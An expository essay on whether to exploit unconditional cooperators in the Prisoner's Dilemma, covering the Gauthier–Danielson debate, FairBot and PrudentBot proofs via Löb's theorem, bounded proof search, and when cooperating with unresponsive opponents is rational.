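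Few people seem to behave like CooperateBot. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, asked participants what they expected their partner to do and counted how often they cooperated while expecting defection. In the one-shot game, this happened in 1.5% of decisions by participants low in altruism and 2.8% of decisions by those high in altruism. In the repeated games, it stayed below 6% for both groups. The altruistic participants gave away an average of €4 out of €10 when asked to share money with someone who had no say, but cooperating with an expected defector would have meant giving up the whole €10.

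These figures probably understate the number of unconditional cooperators, because they leave out people who would have cooperated regardless but expected their partner to cooperate. A better design would measure how the same people respond to both kinds of partner.

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2017), in *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game*, used a statistical model to divide people's cooperation into reciprocity, which depends on how the partner behaved earlier, and a "cooperation bias", which doesn't. Participants showed a stronger bias towards partners who smiled than towards partners who looked angry. If p is the chance that someone cooperates when you cooperate, and q is the chance that they cooperate when you defect, this bias raises both, while reciprocity widens the gap between them. Most people are therefore neither completely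 unresponsive nor perfect conditional cooperators, and the same person can be closer to one or the other depending on whom they are facing.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Philosophers were arguing about whether to exploit unconditional cooperators long before anyone designed PrudentBot. The dispute started with the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who hoped to show that people who rationally pursue their own interests have reason to accept moral constraints. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), Gauthier was the first to point out, in 1969, that contracts have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma when no state enforces them. Each party worries that the other won't perform, so neither does.

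In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits them most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate, and defects against straightforward maximisers. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, summarises the case for being a constrained maximiser. Mutual restraint leaves everyone better off than a free-for-all, and people who are willing to restrain themselves get more chances to take part in it. Gauthier hoped that the rational disposition and the moral one would turn out to be the same.

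In *The Visible Hand of Morality*, a review of Gauthier's book, Danielson (1988) objected that the constrained maximiser is more generous than this argument can justify. Its willingness to cooperate benefits it only with partners who would otherwise defect, and an unconditional cooperator would cooperate anyway. Danielson therefore proposed a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only when it must to get cooperation in return and exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless.

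Philipps explains the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperation with two merchants. The conditionally cooperative merchant, who follows Gauthier, always sells at a fair price, though he won't give his goods away. The reciprocally cooperative merchant sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it, and overcharges those who pay whatever is on the label.

Danielson developed the idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he built "moral robots" and entered them in tournaments of games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. He agreed with Gauthier that rational choice can include moral constraint. He didn't count cooperation in repeated games as moral, because a player who cooperates today to keep a profitable partner tomorrow is only being selfish. His test case was a single encounter in which each player knows the other's strategy. He wrote the players in PROLOG, a logic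 programming language, so that they could recognise each other's strategies, which made the encounter effectively a program game.

With the usual values, the four types score as follows against each other (the payoff goes to the type on the left):

| | Unconditional cooperator | Straightforward maximiser | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
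| **Straightforward maximiser** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator gets the highest score available in every column. It differs from the constrained maximiser only against unconditional cooperators, against whom it scores 5 points instead of 3. PrudentBot differs from FairBot in the same way against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues made this change for the same reason as Danielson. They wrote of wasted utility, whereas Gauthier thought the 2 points had moral significance.

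The table assumes that two constrained maximisers can work out that they should cooperate, which isn't obvious if each is waiting to see what the other will do. Danielson knew of this problem. In a note to his review he describes a related rule called Selfsame Cooperation, under which a player cooperates with anyone who is committed to Selfsame Cooperation towards that player. The rule looks circular, but PROLOG lets a program look up the conditions in another program's rules without running them. Each player can check that the other has the right rule and stop there. Two players with this rule cooperate, and both defect against an unconditional cooperator, whose rule has no conditions at all. (Danielson credits the idea behind the reciprocal cooperator to the game theorist Nigel Howard, who is not the Howard who wrote MIRROR.)

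In the same notes, he also acknowledged that his claim to have solved the Prisoner's Dilemma still had to face the "unexpected deviousness" of a real tournament, and he invited readers to take part in one. He had argued elsewhere that conditional cooperation was the better choice in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played each other repeatedly. This was probably because Axelrod's programs couldn't read each other. The only way to find out whether a partner would keep cooperating when exploited was to exploit it, and most partners would stop cooperating.

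### The "moral monster" reply

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". According to Philipps, Danielson answered the moral charge with an argument about what happens to a society as its members compete, rather than saying that he was only interested in what was rational.

He argues that constrained maximisers do harm by supporting unconditional cooperators, who are harmless in themselves but are exploited by straightforward maximisers. This support therefore helps the straightforward maximisers too. If reciprocal cooperators took the place of constrained maximisers, the unconditional cooperators would disappear, and the straightforward maximisers would have no one left to exploit. Philipps credits Gauthier with a 1988 comparison to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to deprive the foxes of food.

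We can check the argument with the payoffs above. Suppose people meet at random in a large society where a fraction u are unconditional cooperators and the rest are constrained maximisers. Everyone gets 3 points per match. A straightforward maximiser who joins them gets 5 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 4u. This is more than the 3 points from cooperating only if unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the society.

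It may not stay below that level, though, because the two cooperative types score the same when there is nobody to exploit them, and nothing keeps the number of unconditional cooperators down. If reciprocal cooperators replace the constrained maximisers, an unconditional cooperator averages only 3u, while a reciprocal cooperator averages 3 + 2u. Unconditional cooperators always score lower, so they become rare if people copy whoever is doing well. Danielson's mechanism therefore works under these assumptions.

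Replacing reciprocal cooperators with constrained maximisers at first harms only the unconditional cooperators, who then face two kinds of exploiter instead of one. It doesn't punish the straightforward maximisers, who cause the problem, because they get 1 point from either a reciprocal cooperator or a constrained maximiser. They suffer only later, once the unconditional cooperators have gone.

Danielson mentions a possible defence of exploiting unconditional cooperators in his notes, citing the biologist John Maynard Smith. Maynard Smith argued that a social contract is stable only if members punish defectors and also treat anyone who won't join in the punishment as a defector. On this view an unconditional cooperator isn't entirely innocent, because they cooperate with defectors and leave the punishing to everyone else. This gives us a reason to press them to do their share, but not obviously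 a reason to take whatever we can get from them, and a reciprocal cooperator would exploit them even in a society without any defectors.

Philipps rejects Danielson's argument by replacing the rabbits with people. By the same reasoning, one should get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have no one to attack. Philipps says that a state that considered itself bound by pure reason in this way "would have given up as a moral entity," and he concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

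His example is effective, but it differs slightly from Danielson's case. Danielson's argument is about people who would go on cooperating with someone who cheats them. Asylum seekers are targets because they are vulnerable, and a vulnerable person may be an ordinary conditional cooperator. The example does show that leaving predators without prey isn't enough to justify an action, because the same reasoning would justify removing people who have done nothing wrong.

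Philipps also describes a historical case that is closer to Danielson's. In the late eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham argued that usurers, like pike in a pond of carp, do society a service by shaking sluggish people into looking after themselves. German liberals took up the argument and got criminal punishment for usury abolished. The criminal code of 1871 didn't mention usury, but this changed soon afterwards. The most attractive feature of the argument for exploiting these victims is that they can learn. A customer who gets overcharged may start to bargain. Against reciprocal cooperators, an unconditional cooperator who becomes a conditional one goes from 0 points to 3, while constrained maximisers give unconditional cooperators no reason to change. The argument is much weaker for people who can't learn to protect themselves, such as small children or people with dementia, and reciprocal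 cooperators make no exception for them.

### "Irrational to spare" and "permissible to exploit"

The case for defecting against unresponsive opponents shows, under its assumptions, that an agent does worse by sparing them. This depends only on the payoffs, so it applies equally to a rock, a virus and a generous person. It doesn't show that exploiting them is permissible, which is trivially true for the rock but very doubtful for the person.

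Gauthier has more trouble separating the two than most people would. If moral constraints are supposed to be the ones a rational person benefits from accepting, he needs to explain how a person benefits from sparing someone who would cooperate anyway, and the moral judgement "moral monster" doesn't explain that. Koons makes the more general point that Gauthier's first argument shows it is rational to be trustworthy in reciprocal exchanges, but doesn't yet show it is rational to be just, where a just person gives others a fair share of the benefits of cooperation and demands a fair share in return. A reciprocal cooperator is perfectly trustworthy towards everyone who insists on it but isn't just towards people who don't insist, so Gauthier needs a further argument to rule out such a cooperator.

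One could easily supply a reason not to exploit unconditional cooperators from outside the theory, by saying that people matter in themselves, whether or not they can punish you for ignoring them. Gauthier (1988) discusses this kind of answer in *Moral Artifice*, his reply to Danielson and two other reviewers. He quotes one of them, Jean Hampton, who expects him to ask what reason anyone would have for respecting a person's objective value and accepts that the challenge is fair. The other reviewer, Annette Baier, agrees with him that a morality based on family and affection exposes people to exploitation. This makes Danielson's objection especially awkward, because a reciprocal cooperator would exploit the people who give unconditionally out of affection.

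If you don't share Gauthier's aim of deriving morality from rational self-interest, you can consistently say that defecting against a generous person would benefit you more than cooperating, and that you still shouldn't do it. In the same way, we say that keeping a lost wallet would benefit the person who finds it, and that they should return it anyway.

Whether exploitation is unfair also depends on what the other side agreed to. A player who submits CooperateBot to a tournament knows the rules and could have submitted something else, so taking 5 points from them is no worse than taking an undefended queen in chess. The customer who trusts the price on the label hasn't agreed to a contest, so exploiting that trust is harder to justify.

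Kuipers (2022) argues that badly formulated game theory models can do harm when the strategy they recommend is to exploit partners who trust you. If many people followed such models, trust in society would decline, and with it the ability to deal with threats such as climate change. This is an objection to applying the arithmetic where its assumptions fail, because if trust can decline, later matches depend on what you do in this one. Barasz and colleagues also deny that their theorems have direct implications for human beings, writing that people's ability to read each other bears only "the slightest analogy" to programs that exchange source code. You rarely know that a person will cooperate whatever you do, and someone who seems unresponsive may well remember how you treated them.

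## How a program can detect an unresponsive opponent

Unresponsive opponents are easier to identify in a program game than among people, because your program can read its opponent's code. But checking the code for `return C` won't catch all of them, since a program with thousands of lines can also cooperate with everyone. Your program has to work out what the opponent will do. FairBot does this by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, but it can find such a proof for both CooperateBot and a conditional cooperator, so the proof isn't enough to distinguish them.

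### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for its proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express claims about both, such as "this program returns C when it reads that one". FairBot's code looks like this:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
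```

FairBot defects against DefectBot, because "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is false and (we assume) PA proves only true statements.

It is harder to see that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has code that lets it go first, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch reports that he saw dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and that all of them, including him, got it wrong at first.

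The two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which says that if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA can prove S. In other words, PA can prove that its own proofs of S are reliable only if it can also prove S. Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture. It seems safe to say that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. But if PA could prove that, it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

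The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". (Sentences can refer to their own provability by a standard technique, much as a program can print its own code.)
2. If L is provable, then PA can check the proof, so PA also proves "L is provable". Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
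3. PA can follow the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
4. By our assumption, PA also proves "if S is provable, then S is true". Therefore PA proves "if L is provable, then S is true".
5. The last sentence is L itself. So L is provable, and by step 2 S is provable too.

Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if S is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. PA can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

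The two programs don't need to be identical. Suppose two people write FairBots independently, and let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". If either statement is provable, the other is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and from this conditional Löb's theorem gives a proof of "A and B". Barasz and colleagues note that this still works if the two FairBots use different programming languages, or even search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything the argument needs.

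Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection would be just as consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Duclaux and colleagues study the opposite case, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, even though each would have cooperated if it had found no proof.

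### What FairBot fails to check

FairBot can prove directly from CooperateBot's code, without Löb's theorem, that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates too and gives up 2 points.

FairBot correctly proves that its opponent cooperates. But the value of defecting depends on q, the chance that the opponent cooperates if FairBot defects, and FairBot doesn't look for information about q. It reaches the same result against CooperateBot, for which q is 1, as against another FairBot, for which q is 0.

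### PrudentBot's two searches

PrudentBot adds a second search:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if (PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
        and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D"):
        return C
    return D
```

The first search is the same as FairBot's and makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second search checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, as a substitute for checking whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. Using DefectBot, which really does defect, avoids the trivially true statements that PrudentBot could prove about its own defection.

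PrudentBot needs both searches. With only the second, it would cooperate with DefectBot, because DefectBot defects against DefectBot, and it would get 0 points.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, meaning that PA proves no contradictions. PrudentBot needs this axiom when, for example, its opponent is FairBot. The second search then has to find a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only when its own search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

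PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot also requires knowing that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). In fact, PA can't prove that *any* statement lacks a proof in PA. PA+1 can, at least in simple cases like this one, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

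With that in place, we can go through PrudentBot's four main matches.

Against CooperateBot, the first search succeeds. The second fails, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 doesn't prove false statements, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5 points.

**Against DefectBot**, the first search fails, so PrudentBot defects and gets 1 point.

**Against FairBot**, the second search succeeds, as above, and PA can verify this. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot will cooperate with FairBot if and only if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. PrudentBot behaves like a second FairBot in this match, so they cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem.

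When PrudentBot plays against itself, it has to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this because PrudentBot defects whenever its first search fails, and PA+1 can prove that the search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. The rest of the argument is the same as against FairBot, so the two PrudentBots cooperate.

| Opponent | First search | Second search | PrudentBot gets | FairBot gets |
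|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Succeeds | Fails | 5 | 3 |
| DefectBot | Fails | Succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | Succeeds | Succeeds | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | Succeeds | Succeeds | 3 | 3 |

If PrudentBot ran both searches in PA, it would still defect against CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues point out that it could no longer cooperate with itself. It couldn't cooperate with FairBot either, since PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It would get 1 point instead of 3 against each. A PrudentBot that runs its second search in a much stronger system than PA+1 can cooperate with more opponents and is no easier to exploit.

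The DefectBot test is only a proxy, though, and programs that fool it are easy to write. Suppose an opponent cooperates with everyone except programs whose text exactly matches DefectBot's. It passes both of PrudentBot's searches, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3 points, when almost any program that defects would get 5. The test also goes wrong with a FairBot that has one added line making it cooperate with DefectBot. This opponent would cooperate if PrudentBot did, but PrudentBot's second search fails, so they both defect and get 1 point each.

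Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is arguably good enough for the opponents one might expect to meet. They expect some programs to ignore predictions of other programs' behaviour, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others to depend on such predictions in a meaningful way. They don't expect more contrived programs, such as one that rewards anyone who provably cooperates with DefectBot, to arise naturally. That expectation seems reasonable for programs that people write to score well, but less so if some players punish anyone who exploits CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does.

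### Why it takes a third program

It feels clumsy to bring DefectBot into a match between two other programs, so Barasz and colleagues looked for an alternative. They proved that none exists, at least among programs that work the way FairBot and PrudentBot do.

A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it and certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, but only PrudentBot consults a simpler program, DefectBot. By Theorem 4.10, if a modal agent consults no simpler programs and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

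For the proof, let X be an agent of this kind, and let O be the statement "X's opponent cooperates with X".

- X consults no third program, so its action depends only on what PA can prove about O.
- Against CooperateBot, PA obviously proves O.
- Against FairBot, O is true exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. We assumed that such a proof exists. PA can check it, so PA proves O here as well.
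- PA therefore proves O in both matches, and nothing else that PA can prove about O differs between them. So X does the same thing in both matches, and since it cooperates with FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Once FairBot's cooperation is provable, it looks just like CooperateBot's. The two programs differ in how they would treat a defector, but X cannot check this.

Taking its own action into account does not help a program cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. MatchBot looks for a proof of "my opponent cooperates if and only if I do", and CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent gains nothing by considering proofs about its own action, because an equivalent agent exists that considers only its opponent's. Both programs cooperate with FairBot, so both must cooperate with CooperateBot.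 Searching for proofs in PA+1 doesn't help either, because "PA+1 proves O" is equivalent to a statement about what PA can prove, and the theorem already covers such statements.

CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot without consulting a third program, but it isn't a counterexample. It compares texts, so it isn't a modal agent, and it also defects against FairBot.

### Opponents that randomise

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This rules out some opponents that are clearly worth cooperating with, such as the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. The randomness keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever, because each level of simulation has some chance of being the last.

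The ε-grounded FairBot has a drawback: it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, it defects against DefectBot only 90% of the time, so the original PrudentBot cannot prove that it always does so, and PrudentBot defects. The ε-grounded FairBot then copies that defection 90% of the time, and PrudentBot averages 1.4 points instead of the 3 it could have had.

The probabilistic PrudentBot in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* fixes this with a threshold θ. It still has to prove that the opponent cooperates with it, but its second proof only has to show that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, it cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and this PrudentBot cooperate with each other. Programmers who want to cooperate can therefore choose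 different programs from this group without agreeing on one beforehand.

If the threshold is too low, PrudentBot will cooperate with some opponents when it would score more by defecting. Even against an opponent that always cooperates with cooperators, cooperating scores more than defecting only if q is below 0.5, which suggests setting θ slightly above 0.5. With θ at 0.4, PrudentBot would cooperate with the earlier program that also cooperates with 60% of defectors, and would score 0.4 points less on average than if it defected.

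The right threshold depends on the payoffs. The paper uses T=4 instead of 5, which makes defecting less tempting. Cooperating is then the better choice whenever q is below 2/3, which is also the highest ε the paper allows.

### Programs with a limited search budget

FairBot and PrudentBot as described so far are not quite programs, because no algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given statement. A search might never end if there is no proof to find, so a real program has to limit its search.

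DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols. It defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is too small for any such proof, DupocBot defects against everyone. If k is large enough, it behaves like FairBot. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough.

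DupocBot also cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough. The proof it needs has a fixed length, apart from the roughly log k symbols needed to write down k. So a larger k makes DupocBot more likely to give up 2 points by cooperating with CooperateBot.

Limiting PrudentBot's searches is harder, because its second search often has to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can take more work than the search itself. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

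AntiBot can't find a proof of k symbols or fewer that it defects against itself, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false statement. So its search fails and it defects, which means "AntiBot defects against itself" is true but has no proof that short. It follows that k symbols aren't always enough to prove that a search of budget k failed, and thus to prove what the program did next. If they were, you could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects.

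Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot solved this problem by moving from PA to PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues say that with limits, there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. Suppose PrudentBot and DupocBot both have budget k. PrudentBot has to prove, within k symbols, that DupocBot's search of k symbols fails against DefectBot. If it could, the proof system could also prove, in about k symbols, that the system contains no contradiction of about that length.

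For any length n, the system can prove that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction, because this only requires checking finitely many proofs. The shortest proof of this fact must have at least n^c symbols for some constant c above zero, but nobody knows whether about n symbols would be enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem.

| Opponent of PrudentBot, both with budget k | If the short proofs exist | If they don't |
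|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 5 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 |

The top two rows don't depend on the open problem. A PrudentBot with a large enough budget will certainly exploit CooperateBot, but it is uncertain whether it can distinguish a more sophisticated opponent from CooperateBot. If it can't, it loses the mutual cooperation it was designed to preserve.

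Giving the second search a larger budget than the first may well work against opponents of a known size, since whenever a search fails, there is a proof that it failed. But any budget you choose may be too small for an opponent with a much larger one.

Even unlimited searches have a version of this problem. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs called WaitFairBots, each using a stronger proof system than the last. A WaitFairBot cooperates if its proof system is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. The systems are all consistent, so the consistency condition never changes what a WaitFairBot does, but an opponent using a much weaker system can't prove that. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also defects against every WaitFairBot beyond some point in the series.

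### The cost of misclassification

A program can misjudge a cooperating opponent in two ways. If it mistakes CooperateBot for a conditional cooperator, as FairBot does, it cooperates and gets 3 points instead of the 5 it would get by defecting. If it mistakes a conditional cooperator for CooperateBot and defects, the opponent defects too, and the program gets 1 point instead of 3.

With the usual payoffs, you lose 2 points in a single match whether you mistakenly cooperate with CooperateBot or mistakenly defect against a conditional cooperator. So if you are sure that your opponent is one of these two, you should defect only if you think it is more likely to be CooperateBot. The mistakes affect the other player very differently, however. The first gives CooperateBot's player 3 points instead of 0, while the second gives the conditional cooperator's player 1 instead of 3, so both of you lose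 2 points.

In repeated games the second mistake can lose a program many more points. A program called DOWNING made it in the first of Axelrod's tournaments, where programs had to learn about each other from play. DOWNING estimated the p and q from earlier, which here are how often its opponent cooperated after DOWNING cooperated (p) and after DOWNING defected (q). It then chose whatever would score best in the long run given those estimates. If p and q were similar, it defected, and if p was much higher, it cooperated.

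This is a sensible way to detect unresponsive opponents, but DOWNING started with both p and q set to 0.5. In effect, it assumed that every new opponent chose moves at random, so it defected in the first round. It defected in the second round too, because the opponent had made its first move before seeing any of DOWNING's, so that move gave no evidence of how the opponent would respond.

Many opponents were responsive and punished defection. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, was fairly forgiving. A program that defects twice against it and then cooperates gets 5, 1 and 0 points in the first three rounds, a total of 6 instead of the 9 it would have got by cooperating throughout. But another entry never cooperated again once its opponent had defected. Over 200 rounds, DOWNING could get at most 204 points against that entry, whereas mutual cooperation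 would have given it 600.

DOWNING finished tenth out of fifteen. Axelrod reported that it would have won by a large margin if it had initially assumed that its opponents were responsive. This is hard to check directly because, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), only a report of the first tournament survives, so nobody can rerun the original program.

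Starting with the optimistic assumption is sometimes worse. Suppose DOWNING had begun with p at 1 and q at 0, and met an unconditional cooperator. It would have had no reason ever to defect, so it would never have learned that q was also 1. Over 200 rounds it would have got 600 points instead of the 1,000 it could have got by always defecting. Axelrod's first tournament had no unconditional cooperators, so optimism would have lost DOWNING few points there. PrudentBot can learn how an opponent treats defectors by reading the opponent's code, without having to defect first.

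But PrudentBot also makes a pessimistic assumption, because it treats an opponent as a rock whenever it can't prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The proof search may have failed only because it ran out of budget. This is most likely to happen against opponents more complicated than the program itself, so these are the ones it will wrongly try to exploit. This suggests that a program should try to exploit an opponent only after proving that it is a rock, not merely after failing to prove that it isn't.

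The argument is convincing as far as the payoffs go, but it is hard to build a program that follows it. Suppose we reverse PrudentBot's second search, so that the program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, unless it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This program is still unexploitable and still gets 5 points against CooperateBot, but FairBot won't cooperate with it. FairBot would have to prove in PA that the program won't find a proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PA can't prove that any given search for a proof in PA will fail. So they both defect. Two copies of the reversed program defect against each other for the same reason.

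One possible solution is to limit the program's search for a chance to exploit its opponent. Once it has found a proof that both sides can cooperate, it would search only a fixed amount further for a proof that it could defect and still receive cooperation. An opponent with a larger search budget could then check all of that extra search and confirm that it finds no such proof. This is only a suggestion, and two such programs would each have to check the other's search, which could bring back the bounded consistency problem.

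## When cooperating with an unresponsive opponent is rational

PrudentBot runs its second search to get 5 points against CooperateBot instead of 3. This helps only if exploiting CooperateBot loses you less than 2 points elsewhere. The argument for defecting assumed that you lose nothing elsewhere, that the opponent's action is fixed, and that the payoffs include everything you care about. If any of these assumptions fails, it can be rational to cooperate with CooperateBot, and occasionally even with DefectBot.

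Cooperating is rational only if something you value depends on it and is worth more than the 2 points you give up against CooperateBot or the 1 point against DefectBot. Suppose a bystander gives you 3 points whenever you cooperate with CooperateBot. You should cooperate, because you get 6 points in total instead of 5. But if the bystander gives you 3 points whatever you do, you should defect, for a total of 8.

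There are at least four ways to meet this condition without a bystander:

- **Observers:** other programs check how you treat CooperateBot before they decide how to treat you.
- **Selection:** someone sent you CooperateBot because of how you would treat it.
- **Doubt:** the opponent may be a conditional cooperator that you have mistaken for CooperateBot.
- **Other payoffs:** you care about what the other player gets, or the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with.

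Observers and selection are exceptions to the rule that you should defect against unresponsive programs. In both cases, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and the opponent still ignores you, but a policy of cooperating scores more overall. Doubt about whether the opponent is unresponsive isn't an exception, because the rule is still correct and you don't know whether it applies. Different payoffs make it a different game, which the rule doesn't cover.

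### Observer programs

Suppose that 10% of your possible opponents are CooperateBots, which cooperate whatever you do. The other 90% are observer programs, which cooperate with you only if you would cooperate both with them and with CooperateBot. You have to choose one program to play every match.

| Your policy | Against a rock (10%) | Against an observer (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare rocks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
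| Exploit rocks | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |

Exploiting rocks gains you 2 points in a tenth of your matches and loses you 2 points in all the others. If r is the share of rocks, sparing them yields 3 points on average, and exploiting them yields 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r. In general, sparing is better if R > rT + (1 − r)P, which rearranges to

(R − P) / (T − P) > r.

With the usual values, the left side is 1/2, so it is rational to cooperate with unresponsive opponents if they make up less than half of the possible opponents.

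This result is about policies. In a match against a rock, defecting still earns 2 more points than cooperating, and if the rock were the only other thing in the world, an agent should defect. What an agent should do against a rock therefore depends on which other opponents it might have met.

Most populations also contain programs that behave the same however you treat rocks. You score 3 points against a FairBot and 1 against a DefectBot under either policy, so neither affects the comparison. The better policy depends on whether observers outnumber rocks. With 3 rocks, 2 observers and 15 FairBots, exploiting the rocks gains you 6 points against them and loses you 4 against the observers.

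The stakes matter as well as the number of observers. If you play the rock for a hundred times as much as you play anyone else, cooperating with it is worthwhile only if there are more than a hundred observers. This is a problem for the hope that a powerful AI would try to impress other agents by repaying the people who released it. Those people would be handing over an enormous prize, and the observers would together have to offer even more.

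Even a causal agent choosing during the match can have a reason to cooperate with rocks. Suppose that each observer tests your program by running it once against CooperateBot, and that your program can't distinguish a test from a real match. In a test, cooperating causes the observer to cooperate later, which earns you 2 points. In a real match with a rock, cooperating loses you 2 points. A causal agent maximising its player's score should therefore cooperate if it is more likely to be in a test. There is one test for every observer and one real match for every rock, so it should cooperate if observers outnumber rocks, which is the same condition as before.

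### TrollBot, JustBot and PsTitTatBot

Observers can see how you treat any program, and they may reward perverse behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with you if and only if it can prove that you cooperate with DefectBot. An unexploitable program never cooperates with DefectBot, so it cannot get TrollBot to cooperate.

Cooperating with DefectBot could still be worthwhile if some of the other opponents are TrollBots. TrollBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with DefectBot, even one that defects against TrollBot. Such a program gets 5 points from TrollBot, while a program that defects against both bots gets 1 point from each. Cooperating with DefectBot therefore gains 4 points per TrollBot and loses 1 point per DefectBot, so it is worthwhile if there is more than one TrollBot for every four DefectBots.

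JustBot cooperates with you if it can prove that you cooperate with FairBot, regardless of how you treat JustBot itself. You could therefore get 5 points by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot. A program that cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to FairBot's does this.

JustBot and FairBot both cooperate with an opponent if and only if they can prove that it cooperates with FairBot, so they act alike against every opponent. PrudentBot treats opponents alike if they provably act alike, so it can't defect against JustBot while cooperating with FairBot. It cooperates with both, and gets 3 points against JustBot.

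When Barasz and colleagues announced their paper online, a reader proposed a series of observers called PsTitTatBots (for "pseudo tit-for-tat"). Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates you against the level below and copies what you did. If you defect against CooperateBot, level 1 will defect against you. If you respond by defecting against level 1, level 2 will defect against you, and so on.

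| Your policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect against every level, like PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate with every level | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect against level 0 only | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Compared with cooperating with every level, PrudentBot gains 2 points at level 0 and loses 2 at every level above it. In the discussion that followed, someone replied that they were happy to defect against all of these programs unless the higher levels were more common than CooperateBot. With the usual payoffs, that is exactly the condition under which cooperating with every level does better than PrudentBot's policy.

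The last row of the table is a compromise in which you exploit CooperateBot, then accept 0 points at level 1 to restore cooperation from level 2 upwards. This beats PrudentBot's policy if levels 2 and above combined are more than half as common as level 1. It also beats cooperating with every level if CooperateBots are more than one and a half times as common as level 1.

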